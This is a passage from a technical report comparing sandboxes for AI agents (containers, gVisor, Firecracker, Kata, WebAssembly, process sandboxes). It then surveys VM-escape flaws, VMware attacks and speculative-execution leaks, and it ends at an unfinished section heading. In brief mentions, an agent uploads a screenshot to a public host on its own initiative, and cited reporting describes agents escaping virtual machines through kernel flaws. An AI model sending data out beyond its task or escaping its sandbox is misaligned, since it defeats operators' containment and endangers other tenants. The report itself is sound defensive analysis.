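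gVisor's introduction goes further, stating that a breakout requires flaws in both layers. That holds for attacks made through system calls. But the sandboxed program also runs directly on the processor, and the host's kernel responds to the traps and interrupts that occur meanwhile. A flaw in that code needs no system call and gives the Sentry no chance to intervene. gVisor's own security model recognises this class of flaw, notes that one example also affected the Xen hypervisor, and leaves the defence to the host.

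Reimplementing Linux limits compatibility, because programs can use only the features that someone has rewritten for the Sentry. gVisor deliberately omits many specialised ones, including some file systems and device commands, but it still supports much of what agents need. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) used gVisor to run three agents, the Chrome browser, a local model server using graphics processors, and Docker itself. Several of the programs ran as root inside gVisor, but this did not give them root access to the host. Docker needed extra settings, and one set of containers needed fixed network addresses because Docker's usual name lookup did not work with gVisor's networking.

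None of these designs stops an agent from sending data out through internet access that its operators have granted. In that demonstration, an agent took a screenshot of a web page, but its chat interface could not display the image, so the agent uploaded it to a public hosting service and replied with the link. The upload was not a sandbox escape, because the operators had given the sandbox internet access. A container or a microVM with the same access would also have allowed it.

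### Firecracker's short list of devices

Firecracker came out of AWS's Lambda service, which runs short customer programs called functions. Lambda originally ran each customer's functions in containers, inside virtual machines reserved for that customer. Agache and colleagues considered it unacceptable for such a service to have to choose between virtual machines, with strong isolation but high overhead, and containers, with low overhead but weaker isolation. A server with a terabyte of memory can hold about 8,000 functions of 128 megabytes each. *Firecracker* puts QEMU's memory overhead at 131 megabytes per virtual machine, so running 8,000 copies of QEMU would use up the terabyte and leave no memory for the functions.

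Firecracker keeps KVM and replaces QEMU. It emulates a network card, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, whereas QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices. The keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines of code, the serial port about 250 and the virtual disk about 1,400. The whole program has roughly 50,000 lines, compared with QEMU's 1.4 million, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Its developers started from crosvm, the monitor in Google's Chrome OS, and removed most of it. The 2020 version had no BIOS (the firmware that starts an ordinary PC) or PCI bus and could not boot Windows.

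The developers also gave guests virtual disks instead of direct access to a host folder. The guest's kernel interprets file names, permissions and directory operations, which host code would have to do if the folder were shared. The host handles only reads and writes at numbered positions on the disk. File system code is large and complicated, so this protects a substantial part of the host's kernel.

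Firecracker is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. For instance, if code tries to read past the end of a buffer, Rust normally stops the program instead of returning whatever lies beyond. Rust does not catch logic errors, such as a missing check on a queue entry that the guest can change at any moment. It also does not protect KVM, which the *Firecracker* paper puts at another 120,000 lines, or the rest of the host's Linux kernel, because these are written mainly in C.

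A separate program called the jailer guards against flaws in Firecracker. It starts with high privileges, sets up namespaces and cgroups, drops its privileges and then launches Firecracker. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, and a seccomp filter limits that process to 36 system calls. A stricter setting also limits the values of their arguments. A guest that took over Firecracker would still be confined to something like a container, with 36 system calls available instead of the about 300 that Docker's default allowed.

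### Start times and memory

The *Firecracker* paper states that a microVM starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead, and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs a second. The measured boot time was about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the requests that configure the microVM, and the measured overhead was about 3 megabytes. Browserbase, which hosts web browsers for agents, explains that the memory figure covers only the monitor. The guest's kernel and programs need their own memory, which may come to gigabytes for an agent with a browser.

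Some of Firecracker's speed came from skipping steps in the guest kernel's start-up, including one that places the kernel at a random address to make flaws in it harder to exploit. The monitor can randomize the address instead, which takes about 2 milliseconds.

Snapshots avoid most of the start-up work. Firecracker can save a running microVM's memory, registers and device state to a file and create any number of copies from it. *Seven Years of Firecracker* (Brooker, 2025) describes how an AWS database service uses snapshots. Booting Linux and starting the database would take perhaps a couple of hundred milliseconds, and restoring a snapshot is orders of magnitude faster. The copies share memory, and a microVM gets its own copy of a page only when it writes to it. The copies also start with identical random-number generators, so they would produce the same secret keys unless the system gives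 each one fresh randomness.

AWS runs each agent session in its own microVM and destroys the microVM when the session ends. A session can last up to eight hours and include thousands of tool calls. A start-up delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters in a session that long, but it would matter for a service that created a new sandbox for every command.

The startup time customers experience also includes the provider's scheduling and networking. In *Benchmarking Cloudflare Containers vs AWS MicroVMs* (2026), Alchemy timed 700 starts of the two commercial services. Starting an AWS microVM from Cloudflare's network, over the public internet, was faster and more predictable than starting one of Cloudflare's own containers. Because each time included scheduling and networking, the result is useful for choosing a provider but does not show that microVMs start faster than containers. Alchemy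 also promotes its own software for connecting the two services.

### Kata Containers

Kata Containers lets operators run virtual machines with tools made for containers, such as Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers. The operator supplies an ordinary container image. Kata starts a virtual machine, and a small program inside it launches the container. The container's code uses the virtual machine's kernel, which it shares only with other containers in the same group.

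Northflank, a hosting company that uses Kata, describes it as an orchestration framework, not an isolation technology. The isolation comes from KVM and the monitor the operator selects, such as QEMU, Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor. According to Northflank's *Firecracker vs Cloud Hypervisor*, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are both small monitors written in Rust, but they differ in features and in the guests they can run. The *Firecracker* paper measured Cloud Hypervisor's memory overhead at 13 megabytes.

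Knowing that a service uses Kata is therefore not enough to judge how well it is isolated. With QEMU, many more lines of host code may handle the guest's requests than with Firecracker, and operators differ in how tightly they confine the monitor's process. File sharing also varies. Kata can share a host folder with the guest through a server process on the host, which must interpret the guest's file requests. Firecracker does not support this kind of sharing, so Kata has to provide the container's files as a virtual disk.

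### How much of the host's kernel still runs

Moving work into a Sentry or a guest kernel should reduce how much the host kernel does. Anjali and colleagues tested this by recording which of the host Linux kernel's 806,318 lines ran during four ten-minute workloads: computation, networking, memory and files. They subtracted the activity of an idle machine and counted each line once, however often it ran.

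| Platform | System calls allowed to the host's kernel | Host-kernel lines that ran | Network round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | About 350 | 63,163 | 146 microseconds |
| Linux container | All but 44 | 90,595 | 149 microseconds |
| gVisor, using KVM | 53 | 91,161 | 319 microseconds |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 371 microseconds |

All three sandboxes ran more of the host kernel's code than a process with no sandbox. Some of the additional code was KVM, which containers do not need. Much of the rest was extra branches, such as checks on resource limits, inside functions that ordinary processes also use. gVisor and containers ran largely the same lines because both used Linux's layered file system and a virtual network bridge. Firecracker left directories and most networking to the guest, so it needed less of that code.

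These counts do not reliably rank the systems by security, because the workloads were ordinary benchmarks and a hostile program would look for system calls that benchmarks never make. A container leaves it about 300 calls to try. Under gVisor or Firecracker, the program cannot call the host kernel directly, and only the Sentry or the monitor makes calls on its behalf. The counts also give the same weight to a line of code that processes an attacker's data and a line that sets up a network card. Anjali and colleagues call coverage by such small tests only a hint about security.

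Call counts show the separation better. During the memory workload, the kernel's main function for mapping memory ran more than a million times with the container, 5,382 times with gVisor and 3,741 times with Firecracker. Most of the host code was still in use, but the sandboxed program had far fewer opportunities to influence what that code did. A flaw in it could still matter, because an attacker may need to reach it only once.

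### Which workloads slow down

Anjali and colleagues measured the speed of the same 2020 versions. All the platforms were about equally fast at pure computation, because each runs ordinary instructions directly on the processor.

The systems differed more in networking. Firecracker's round trips took more than twice as long as an ordinary process's, because each packet had to pass through the guest's network code and then the host's. For large transfers, however, Firecracker matched the host. On a 10-gigabit link, gVisor reached only 0.8 gigabits per second with its own network code and 3.0 with the host's. gVisor's network speed had increased by nearly 800 per cent in the preceding year, so its results here are a poor guide to the current version.

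gVisor was also slowest when a program requested memory in small pieces, since the Sentry has to keep a second set of page mappings. The gap narrowed with larger requests. The Sentry obtains memory from the host 16 megabytes at a time, so a program that asks for a gigabyte causes only 64 calls to the host.

Firecracker did not move written data from memory to permanent storage, which made its file writes appear much faster than even an ordinary process's. The *Firecracker* paper reports only about 13,000 disk operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000 reads. A limit like that would slow an agent that compiles a large project or unpacks thousands of small files more than a few extra microseconds on a call to a remote model would.

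### WebAssembly and process-level sandboxes

WebAssembly is an instruction format for an imaginary processor. A developer compiles a program into a module in this format, and a runtime such as Wasmtime checks the module and translates it into instructions for the real processor. The format has no instruction for making a system call, so a module can affect the outside world only through functions that the surrounding program supplies. If none of those functions opens files, the module cannot open notes.txt.

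A module's memory is normally one continuous block. The runtime keeps every access inside that block, either with explicit checks or by leaving the addresses after it unmapped so that a stray access causes a fault. It also stores return addresses outside the block and checks calls made through pointers, so a module that corrupts its own data still cannot jump to arbitrary code.

The boundary therefore depends on the runtime's translator and on the supplied functions. If the translator wrongly omits a check, the module may gain access to the memory of the surrounding process, and only a sandbox around that process, if the operator has added one, can then contain it. Once compiled, a module can start in well under a millisecond. The main drawback for agents is that a module cannot run ordinary Linux programs. AWS ruled out sandboxes based on a particular language or format for Lambda because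 its customers bring arbitrary Linux binaries.

Process-level sandboxes instead confine a program on the machine where its user already works. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, starts a program in new namespaces, usually without root. The program's file tree is empty at first, and the user chooses which folders to add and whether the program may change them. Bubblewrap uses some of the same kernel features as a container but needs neither an image nor a background service. Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, leaves the file tree in place. The kernel checks operations such as opening a file or making a network connection against a policy, and refuses those the policy forbids.

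Both are convenient for a coding agent on a laptop, because the agent can use the developer's installed tools and edit the real project. Like a container, both let the program use the host's kernel. Much of their security depends on the policy. One that exposes private keys, or lets the program change files that the developer's other tools trust, can make the sandbox ineffective even if the kernel has no flaws.

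### The designs compared

The figures in this table come from different years and machines, so they indicate only rough size. Kata's overhead and limits depend on which virtual machine monitor it uses.

| Design | Interface the code faces | Host kernel shared? | Start time | Overhead | What an agent cannot do inside | Single failure that breaks the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux container | Most of the host's system calls | Yes | No guest kernel to boot | Little for computation or network delay | Load kernel code or reconfigure the host, under normal settings | A flaw in any host-kernel code it can reach, or excessive privileges |
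| gVisor | The Sentry's version of Linux | Not for system calls | No guest kernel to boot | Slower networking and small memory requests | Use Linux features that the Sentry lacks | A host-kernel flaw that needs no system call; other routes usually need two flaws |
| Firecracker | Its guest kernel, then KVM and a few virtual devices | No | 100–150 ms, less from a snapshot | About 3 MB plus the guest's memory; slower disk access | Boot Windows or use devices that Firecracker omits, such as USB | A flaw in KVM; a flaw in Firecracker alone leads only to the jailer's restrictions |
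| Kata Containers | Its guest kernel, then KVM and the chosen monitor's devices | No | Time to boot a virtual machine | About 3 to 131 MB for the monitor, plus the guest's memory | Use devices that the chosen monitor omits | A flaw in KVM, or in a monitor or file-sharing server that the operator has not confined |
| WebAssembly | Functions supplied by the surrounding program | Only through those functions | Under 1 ms once compiled | Memory checks, and the work of recompiling programs | Run ordinary Linux programs | A flaw in the runtime or in a supplied function |
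| Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | The host's system calls, subject to a policy | Yes | Close to an ordinary process | Very little | Use files or connections that the policy withholds | A flaw in the host's kernel, or a policy that allows too much |

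## Which kinds of flaw have let guests escape?

Most published escapes from virtual machines begin with a mistake in host code that handles something the guest controls. The code may use a number without checking it, or keep using memory after freeing it. How much an attacker gains depends largely on which layer contains the flaw, and flaws in KVM are generally worse than flaws in QEMU.

A publicly known flaw normally has a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue, and a severity score out of 10. The score combines answers to a fixed set of questions, such as how much access an attacker needs and whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. Organisations often answer these questions differently for the same flaw.

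### A stale pointer at DigitalOcean

In 2026, researchers from the security firm Terra Security used a flaw they had found in KVM, CVE-2026-99312, to read about 127 gigabytes of a server's memory from inside their own virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. On a shared server, that memory can include data from other customers' virtual machines.

For each virtual processor, KVM keeps a pointer to the nested page table, which confines the guest to its share of the host's memory. When a guest starts a guest of its own, KVM has to switch the pointer to a second table, then switch it back when the inner guest stops. According to The Hacker News, KVM didn't switch it back in one reset path, so the pointer still referred to a page of memory that the kernel had freed. This kind of error, called a use-after-free, is dangerous because the kernel may reuse the freed memory. In this case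 the guest could influence the new contents, which the processor treated as the page table. By forging entries in that table, the guest could potentially reach every page of the host's memory.

The researchers mapped DigitalOcean's memory as read-only. To test whether a guest could also change the host's memory, they altered 32 bytes in a live page of the host's kernel on their own AMD server, which had no other customers. Both tests started with root access inside a guest. An attacker would likewise have to rent or take over a guest on a vulnerable host, because network access to the host is not enough.

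Only AMD hosts with nested virtualisation turned on were vulnerable, because the faulty code is part of KVM's support for nesting on AMD processors. Many of the cloud providers that the researchers surveyed had not enabled nesting on AMD.

A 2022 security fix for a different nested-virtualisation bug introduced the flaw. The fix made the reset path switch back to the outer guest's control block but did not make it switch the page-table pointer. Code that ran later could then use one guest's control block with another guest's page table, a combination it was not designed to handle. The flaw remained in the kernel for just under four years.

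KVM's maintainers learned of the flaw on 21 October 2026 and merged a fix on 2 November that makes KVM reset its memory-management state every time it takes that path. Fixed kernels came out on 17 November, a day before Terra published its analysis. DigitalOcean patched its running hosts and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Operators who relied on a Linux distribution had to wait longer. KBY Technologies' news report *KVM CVE-2026-99312* noted on 21 November that Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix. Operators without the fix could protect their hosts from the flaw by turning off nested virtualisation.

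The Linux kernel's security team scored the flaw at 8.8, with high impact on secrecy, integrity and availability. Red Hat's preliminary score was 5.6 because it counted only the risk of a crash, which is hard to reconcile with the 127 gigabytes of memory the flaw made readable. DigitalOcean treated the flaw as critical, but an operator who patches in order of severity and relied on Red Hat's score could have left it unpatched for weeks. Nobody has published guidance for detecting whether it has already been exploited.

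### Virtual devices

The best-known early escape came from a flaw in device emulation. VENOM, disclosed in May 2015, was a bug in the roughly eleven-year-old code that QEMU used to emulate a floppy disk controller. QEMU stored the guest's commands in a fixed-size buffer without always checking that they fit, so a guest could overwrite QEMU's memory beyond the buffer.

VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) was a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. It affected hosts that used QEMU to supply devices, including many running KVM or Xen. To exploit it, an attacker needed administrator rights in the guest or equivalent access to its devices. Removing the virtual floppy drive did not always help, because the controller's code could stay active without it. Operators had to install a corrected QEMU and then restart or move their guests, since a running QEMU process keeps its old code. DigitalOcean, which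 used KVM and QEMU at the time, notified customers on the day of the announcement in *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015).

VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy controller, is a good reason to use monitors such as Firecracker, which leave that controller out. It is also a good reason to confine the monitor's process, because an attacker who used the flaw could at first do only what the operator allowed QEMU to do.

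### Memory management

Confining the monitor does not help when the flaw is in KVM itself. The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed two such flaws in 2026, Januscape in July and Zapscape in August. Both were in the code for shadow page tables, which KVM still uses on modern x86 processors to support guests within guests.

KVM builds a shadow table from pages of memory and reuses an existing page when it can. Before the Januscape flaw was fixed, KVM looked for a page that covered the right part of the guest's memory but did not check the page's "role", a record of what kind of table it belonged to. It could reuse a page with the wrong role, lose track of which entries referred to it and later free memory that was still in use. The one-line fix described in the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* also compares the role.

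The check had been missing since August 2010. The flaw, CVE-2026-53359, exposed hosts that offered nested virtualisation to untrusted guests. Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*, describes Kim's work as the first publicly documented KVM escape to succeed on both Intel and AMD processors. Arnold (2026) reports in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that an attacker had to be able to load code into the guest's kernel or replace that kernel. Cloud customers can usually do this on their own virtual machines, so the requirement does little to protect a provider.

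Sources differed on where the flaw was. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) placed it on the guest's side, but Arnold, writing for Ubuntu, told operators to patch the host's kernel. Updating only the guest would not have protected the host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* rated the flaw Important, while Arnold calculated a score of 8.4 and had seen others between 7.8 and 9.3.

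Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) came from doing two steps in the wrong order. While handling a memory fault in a guest, KVM checked that the top page of the shadow table was still valid, then reclaimed some old pages to make room for new ones. Reclaiming could invalidate the page KVM had just checked, but KVM continued without checking again, which could lead to another use-after-free. The developers moved the check after the reclaiming step, and KVM now starts handling the fault again if the top page is no longer valid.

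Zapscape affected Linux 5.9 and later. As with Januscape, the attacker needed control of the guest's kernel on a host that offered nested virtualization. Intel hosts were vulnerable only if they also offered guests both four-level and five-level nested page tables, a condition that did not apply to AMD hosts. Kim demonstrated the flaw by running commands as root on a test host. According to The Hacker News, he cautioned that the published code would need substantial adaptation to work against a cloud service. Red Hat gave the flaw a preliminary severity score of 7.0.

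A related flaw followed on Arm processors in September. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access to Host* (2026) describes CVE-2026-89775, in which KVM could skip removing old entries from the processor's cache of address translations. A guest could then read and write a page after the host had freed it. Kim, who also reported this flaw, says a guest could use it to take over the host, but he published no exploit. Few hosts were exposed because nesting on Arm is experimental, needs particular hardware and is off by default. Ubuntu 26.04 was affected, and Linux 6.18.51 and 7.2.5 include fixes.

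Xen had a similar flaw that did not involve nesting. Its original type of guest ran a modified kernel and submitted changes to its page tables to the hypervisor, which checked each one before allowing it. CVE-2015-7835, fixed in October 2015, was a missing check on entries for large pages. It let a hostile guest write to memory that should have been protected, and so take control of the machine. The flaw had existed for more than six years. Guests that relied on the processor's support for virtualisation could not exploit it, because they did not manage memory this way.

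In all these cases, the hypervisor kept a record of memory that had to match another record, and a guest could cause either one to change. Nested virtualisation adds more such records. Checking each value when it arrives is not enough, because a correct value can become wrong later.

### Interrupt controllers

Kim also discovered ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), a flaw in KVM's version of Arm's Interrupt Translation Service. This service is the part of the interrupt controller that converts messages from devices into interrupts for a particular virtual processor. The interrupt controller is one of the few devices that KVM emulates inside the host's kernel. VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* calls ITScape the first published escape research to target KVM on Arm.

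KVM keeps recent translations in a cache. It counts how many parts of the program still refer to each entry, and frees the entry when the count reaches zero. The code that emptied the cache worked correctly when one operation ran it at a time, but several could run it at once and each subtract the same reference, according to MITRE's official catalogue record, *CVE-2026-46316* (2026). KVM could then free an entry that the guest's interrupt settings still used. With the fix, an operation subtracts a reference only for an entry it removed itself.

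The flaw came from a change made in April 2024. It affected Arm hosts running KVM guests on Linux 6.10 or later, and some Red Hat kernels with lower version numbers because Red Hat had copied the change into them. Debian 12's kernel predates the change. An attacker needed root in a guest with at least two virtual processors, and precise timing.

Red Hat and the kernel's security team disagreed about how much that timing mattered. The kernel team scored ITScape at 9.3 because a guest controls all the competing operations and can create the right timing itself. It also counted the escape from guest to host as damage beyond the faulty component. Red Hat scored it at 7.0, treating the timing as an obstacle and not counting the escape as wider damage. Leaving out the escape is odd, since the flaw is important because it lets a guest reach the host. The 9.3 score is more useful for a host shared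 by strangers.

VirtFusion, which sells software for managing virtual machines, found no practical way to block ITScape except updating the kernel, because Arm guests depend on the interrupt service. CIQ's *Mitigating ITScape* suggests reducing exposure before the update by admitting only trusted guests or by no longer using the machine as a virtual machine host. The update requires a reboot, and CIQ advises operators with several hosts to move guests to a patched machine first and bring them back afterwards. It also warns that a kernel with the ITScape fix may lack the fix for CVE-2026-46317, a flaw that can crash the host and was disclosed alongside ITScape.

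Like VENOM, ITScape was a flaw in an emulated device. It gave an attacker control of the host kernel rather than just a host process, because the device was emulated in the kernel for speed.

### Host code behind the virtual machine

A guest can also damage the host even when KVM and the monitor both work correctly. Its network packets enter the host's networking code, which must still treat some of their contents as hostile.

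PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was a flaw in that code. A checksum is a number that lets the receiver detect a damaged packet. To save work, a guest may leave this calculation to the host and send a note of where in the packet the result belongs. Blanco (2026) explains in *PwnEscape* that the host processed this note after validating the packet. The host's code assumed the position was sensible, although the guest had supplied it.

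Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw during a security challenge run by Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs each customer's sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo demonstrated a memory leak against Vercel's live service. Each packet could carry about 32 bytes of host memory out of the sandbox, and the guest could keep sending packets. He crashed a host and took it over only on his own machines, which he had configured to match Vercel's. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown access to a customer's files or secrets.

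The attacker needs to run code in a guest and cannot exploit the flaw by sending packets from elsewhere on the internet. According to Blanco, the flaw exposes hosts whose KVM guests use a virtio network card, a common arrangement. The kernel's maintainers scored the flaw at 9.3. The fix, written by Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, checks the position at five places in the networking code before the kernel relies on it. Tsirkin called it "a defence in depth measure" and said a fuller check on packets entering the kernel was still to come.

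Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* wrongly attributes the flaw to KVM. The mistake is understandable, since a guest escaped from a KVM virtual machine, but it could mislead an operator choosing a defence. Replacing QEMU with Firecracker removes most emulated devices but leaves the host's networking code in place. pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's configuration and described the company's sandbox as hardened beyond normal industry standards.

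Microsoft's Hyper-V has a similar weak point in its virtual network switch, which runs in the kernel of the root partition, the privileged copy of Windows that manages the guests. In CVE-2021-28476, which Microsoft fixed in May 2021, the switch accepted a memory address from a guest's request without checking it. This let a guest crash the host and, in some circumstances, run code on it.

### Containers

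Containers also allow two kinds of escape that don't require a kernel flaw. An operator can give a container too much access, or the runtime that creates the container can set it up incorrectly.

Some sandboxed programs escape by using powers that the operator gave them, usually without realising how much those powers allowed. Privileged mode, which some administrators use to make awkward software run, turns off most of a container's restrictions and gives it access to the host's devices. A shared host folder may contain files that the host's own programs trust. Access to the container engine's control socket is equally dangerous, because the engine normally runs as root and will create any container requested. Criminals have for years taken over container engines whose control interfaces were open to the internet, often to mine cryptocurrency. Software updates don't remove these powers,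 so the operator has to withdraw them.

A KVM flaw can also allow an escape from a privileged container because, according to Arnold, such a container may be able to start KVM guests, which ordinary containers cannot do. Ordinary users with access to KVM raise the same concern. Ubuntu limits that access to root and a special group, while Red Hat Enterprise Linux gives it to all users by default. Kim says CVE-2026-89775 could therefore give a local user root on a Red Hat system if nested virtualisation is also on.

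Runtime flaws tend to arise while a runtime with full privileges is preparing or entering a container. In CVE-2019-5736, root in a container could overwrite runc, the program on the host that had launched it. The developers of runc had assumed that a program in a container could not do this. The fix made runc run from a protected copy. Operators who had mapped the container's root to an ordinary user on the host were already safe.

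In CVE-2024-21626, runc left open a file descriptor for a directory on the host, so a program in the container could start with access to the host's files. Anyone who ran containers from untrusted images was exposed. Version 1.1.12 closes such descriptors before the container's program starts. Running each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine limits the harm from both flaws, because a program that escapes its container is still inside the virtual machine.

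### What turning off nested virtualisation would have blocked

Several advisories recommended turning off nested virtualisation, and the advice was sound for the flaws they covered. It would not have stopped the others.

| Flaw | Faulty code | Exposed hosts | Blocked with nesting off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM's nesting support for AMD | AMD hosts with nesting on | Yes |
| Januscape | KVM's shadow page tables | Intel and AMD hosts with nesting on | Yes |
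| Zapscape | KVM's shadow page tables | AMD hosts with nesting on, and some Intel ones | Yes |
| CVE-2026-89775 | KVM's nesting support for Arm | Arm hosts with nesting on | Yes |
| ITScape | KVM's interrupt controller for Arm | Arm hosts running KVM guests | No |
| PwnEscape | Linux's networking code | Hosts of KVM guests with virtio network cards | No |
| VENOM | QEMU's floppy disk controller | Hosts using the affected QEMU code | No |

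Four of the six flaws from 2026 needed nested virtualization. That is a strong reason to leave it off when no guest needs it, though the sample is small and Kim, who found four of the six, has concentrated on KVM. Turning it off might still leave the vulnerable code in use on unusual hosts where KVM does not use the processor's nested page tables, because KVM then needs shadow page tables even for ordinary guests.

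Some operators, such as companies that run microVMs inside rented virtual machines, cannot turn off nesting. The open-source cloud platform Cozystack faced this problem with Januscape. Cozystack's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that fixed Linux kernels appeared on 4 July, two days before the public disclosure, but Talos Linux, the system Cozystack runs on, had no fixed version yet. The only defence available that day was to turn off nesting, which was impossible for some installations.

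Once Talos had a fixed kernel, Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) told users to install it and turn nesting back on. This advice was right for Januscape and a closely related flaw, but the kernels that fixed Januscape still contained Zapscape. Kim demonstrated Zapscape on Linux 7.1.3, one of those kernels. An operator who turned nesting back on in July was exposed again until the next update.

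Delays like these matter because a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Linux is developed in public, so anyone can study a change once the maintainers merge it. The Zapscape fix had been public for 16 days when Kim disclosed the flaw, and Debian still listed its stable kernels as vulnerable that day. An attacker therefore doesn't need a zero-day to threaten a host running one of those kernels. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes* (2026) describes agents that escaped virtual machines through kernel flaws, and concludes that operators must patch faster.

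### Google's bounty for KVM escapes

Google pays researchers to look for flaws in KVM through a standing competition called kvmCTF (Google, 2024). Google supplies a physical server running a single guest, and participants reserve time to control that guest and must attack the host through a zero-day in KVM. If they succeed, they get a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves they got through, and are paid according to what they achieved.

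| Result | Payment |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen memory address | $100,000 |
| Reading any chosen memory address | $50,000 |
| Writing at a position relative to another address | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host or denying service | $20,000 |
| Reading at a position relative to another address | $10,000 |

Ars Technica reported in July 2026 that Google had paid $250,000 for Januscape, the top amount on that scale. According to Wallen, Yibelo received $50,000 for PwnEscape.

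These amounts are incentives, not estimates of what it costs to find an escape. The rules also cover only flaws in KVM, which is one of the layers a virtual machine depends on. VENOM was in QEMU and PwnEscape was in the networking code, so neither would have qualified, even though a cloud customer would have been just as exposed. Januscape went undetected through 14 years of other scrutiny and then the first two years of the competition. Kim then published three KVM escapes in three consecutive months, which suggests that few had been reported earlier more because few people were looking than because few flaws remained.

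### Attacks on hypervisors in use

None of the KVM flaws of 2026 has a confirmed link to a real attack. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known malicious use of Januscape two days after its disclosure, although demonstration code was public. As of October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of ITScape. The Hacker News found no reports of attacks using PwnEscape or CVE-2026-99312. The lack of reported attacks is only weak reassurance, because an attacker who controls the host's kernel can erase much of the evidence, and a guest that only reads memory may leave no trace.

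VMware's products have a worse record. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three flaws that attackers were already using. Together, the flaws let someone with administrator rights in a guest escape and take control of a host running ESX, which many large companies use. One of the three was in the virtual device that guests use to communicate with the host.

More of the recent attacks on VMware systems avoided the boundary around the guest. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited VMware ESX Zero-Day to Reduce Audit Trail Visibility* (2026) describes how a group called Warp Panda, which attacked the US legal sector, used an ESX flaw, CVE-2026-41709, to weaken the host's logging. This helped the group hide, but the flaw did not let it escape from a guest.

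Others attacked vCenter, the server from which administrators control many ESX hosts. CISA confirmed in October 2026 that ransomware groups were using a vCenter flaw, according to Antipov (2026) in *Пять дыр в VMware, а вымогатели уже используют одну из них*. He also covered four other VMware flaws, one of which affected the isolation of virtual machines. In November, a Chinese-linked espionage group was found to have been bypassing vCenter's login before a patch existed, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Newly Patched VMware vCenter Flaw Exploited as Zero-Day by Chinese APT*.

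Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0011* (2026), an advisory published five days later, covers 23 more flaws in VMware products. The most severe, rated 9.8, again lets an attacker bypass vCenter's login and requires only network access to the server. Arghire (2026), in *VMware Updates Patch Critical ESX, vCenter Vulnerabilities*, notes that others could allow code to run on ESX hosts.

An attacker who controls vCenter does not need to escape from a guest, because vCenter can already start, stop, copy and delete the virtual machines it manages. An operator who patches the hypervisor promptly but lets sandboxes or office computers connect to the management server is still exposed to this easier attack.

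## Can information leak through shared hardware?

A guest can sometimes learn a neighbour's secrets even when the hypervisor has no bugs and its administrators have made no mistakes. Page tables determine which memory a program can read, but they do not hide every effect that other programs have on the machine. All programs on a server share its memory chips. Programs that run on the same processor core, together or in turn, also share its caches and its branch predictors, which predict the next instructions. The speed of these parts depends on what used them last, so a program can learn about its neighbours by timing its own work.

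A cache holds copies of recently used data close to the processor, which saves nanoseconds when a program needs the data again. Suppose an encryption program reads one of two table entries, depending on a bit of its key. The entry it read is now in the cache and the other is not. A second program that shares the cache may be able to tell which entry was read by timing its own memory reads, and so learn the bit without reading any of the first program's memory.

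Careful programmers prevented this by writing encryption code that reads the same addresses whatever the key. That seemed sufficient until 2018, when it became known that a program can also leak information through instructions whose results the processor throws away.

### Speculative execution

A branch is a point in a program where the next instruction depends on a result, such as whether a number is too large. The result may take a long time to arrive from main memory, so the processor predicts it from past behaviour and continues along the likelier path. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work and takes the other path, but the changes to its caches remain. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare these changes to the footprints a hiker leaves in the mud after taking a wrong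 turn and walking back.

For example, a program may check that a requested position lies within a list before reading it. If thousands of earlier requests have passed the check, the processor may predict that the next one will too, and read beyond the end of the list before the check finishes. When the check fails, the processor discards the value it read. But if it had already used that value to choose another address to read, the cache now holds data from that address, and timing later reads can reveal the value.

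### Meltdown, Spectre and Foreshadow

Researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre in January 2018. Meltdown let an ordinary process read the kernel's memory, mainly on Intel processors. At the time, every process's page table included the kernel's memory, marked as off limits to user mode. The affected processors enforced that mark too late, after speculative instructions had already used the data. Kernel developers responded by removing nearly all of the kernel's memory from the page table used while a process runs. The processor therefore has to switch tables at every system call, which slows programs that make many such calls.

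Spectre affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors and has been much harder to fix. It makes the victim's own code speculatively read data that it is allowed to read, so there is no late permission check to repair. One variant exploits wrong predictions about whether a check will pass, as in the list example. Another, called Spectre v2 or branch target injection, exploits predictions about where a jump will lead. Programs share the predictor, so one program's jumps can affect the predictions for another's.

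Foreshadow, disclosed that August, let a guest on affected Intel processors read any host memory in the core's first-level cache, including other guests' memory. In certain cases the processor speculatively treated an address from the guest's page table as a host physical address, skipping the hypervisor's translation through the nested page table. Updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, could not remove the flaw on these chips, so hypervisors empty the cache before running a guest. This is not enough if another program is using the same core at the same time, because that program can load new secrets into the cache.

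### VMScape

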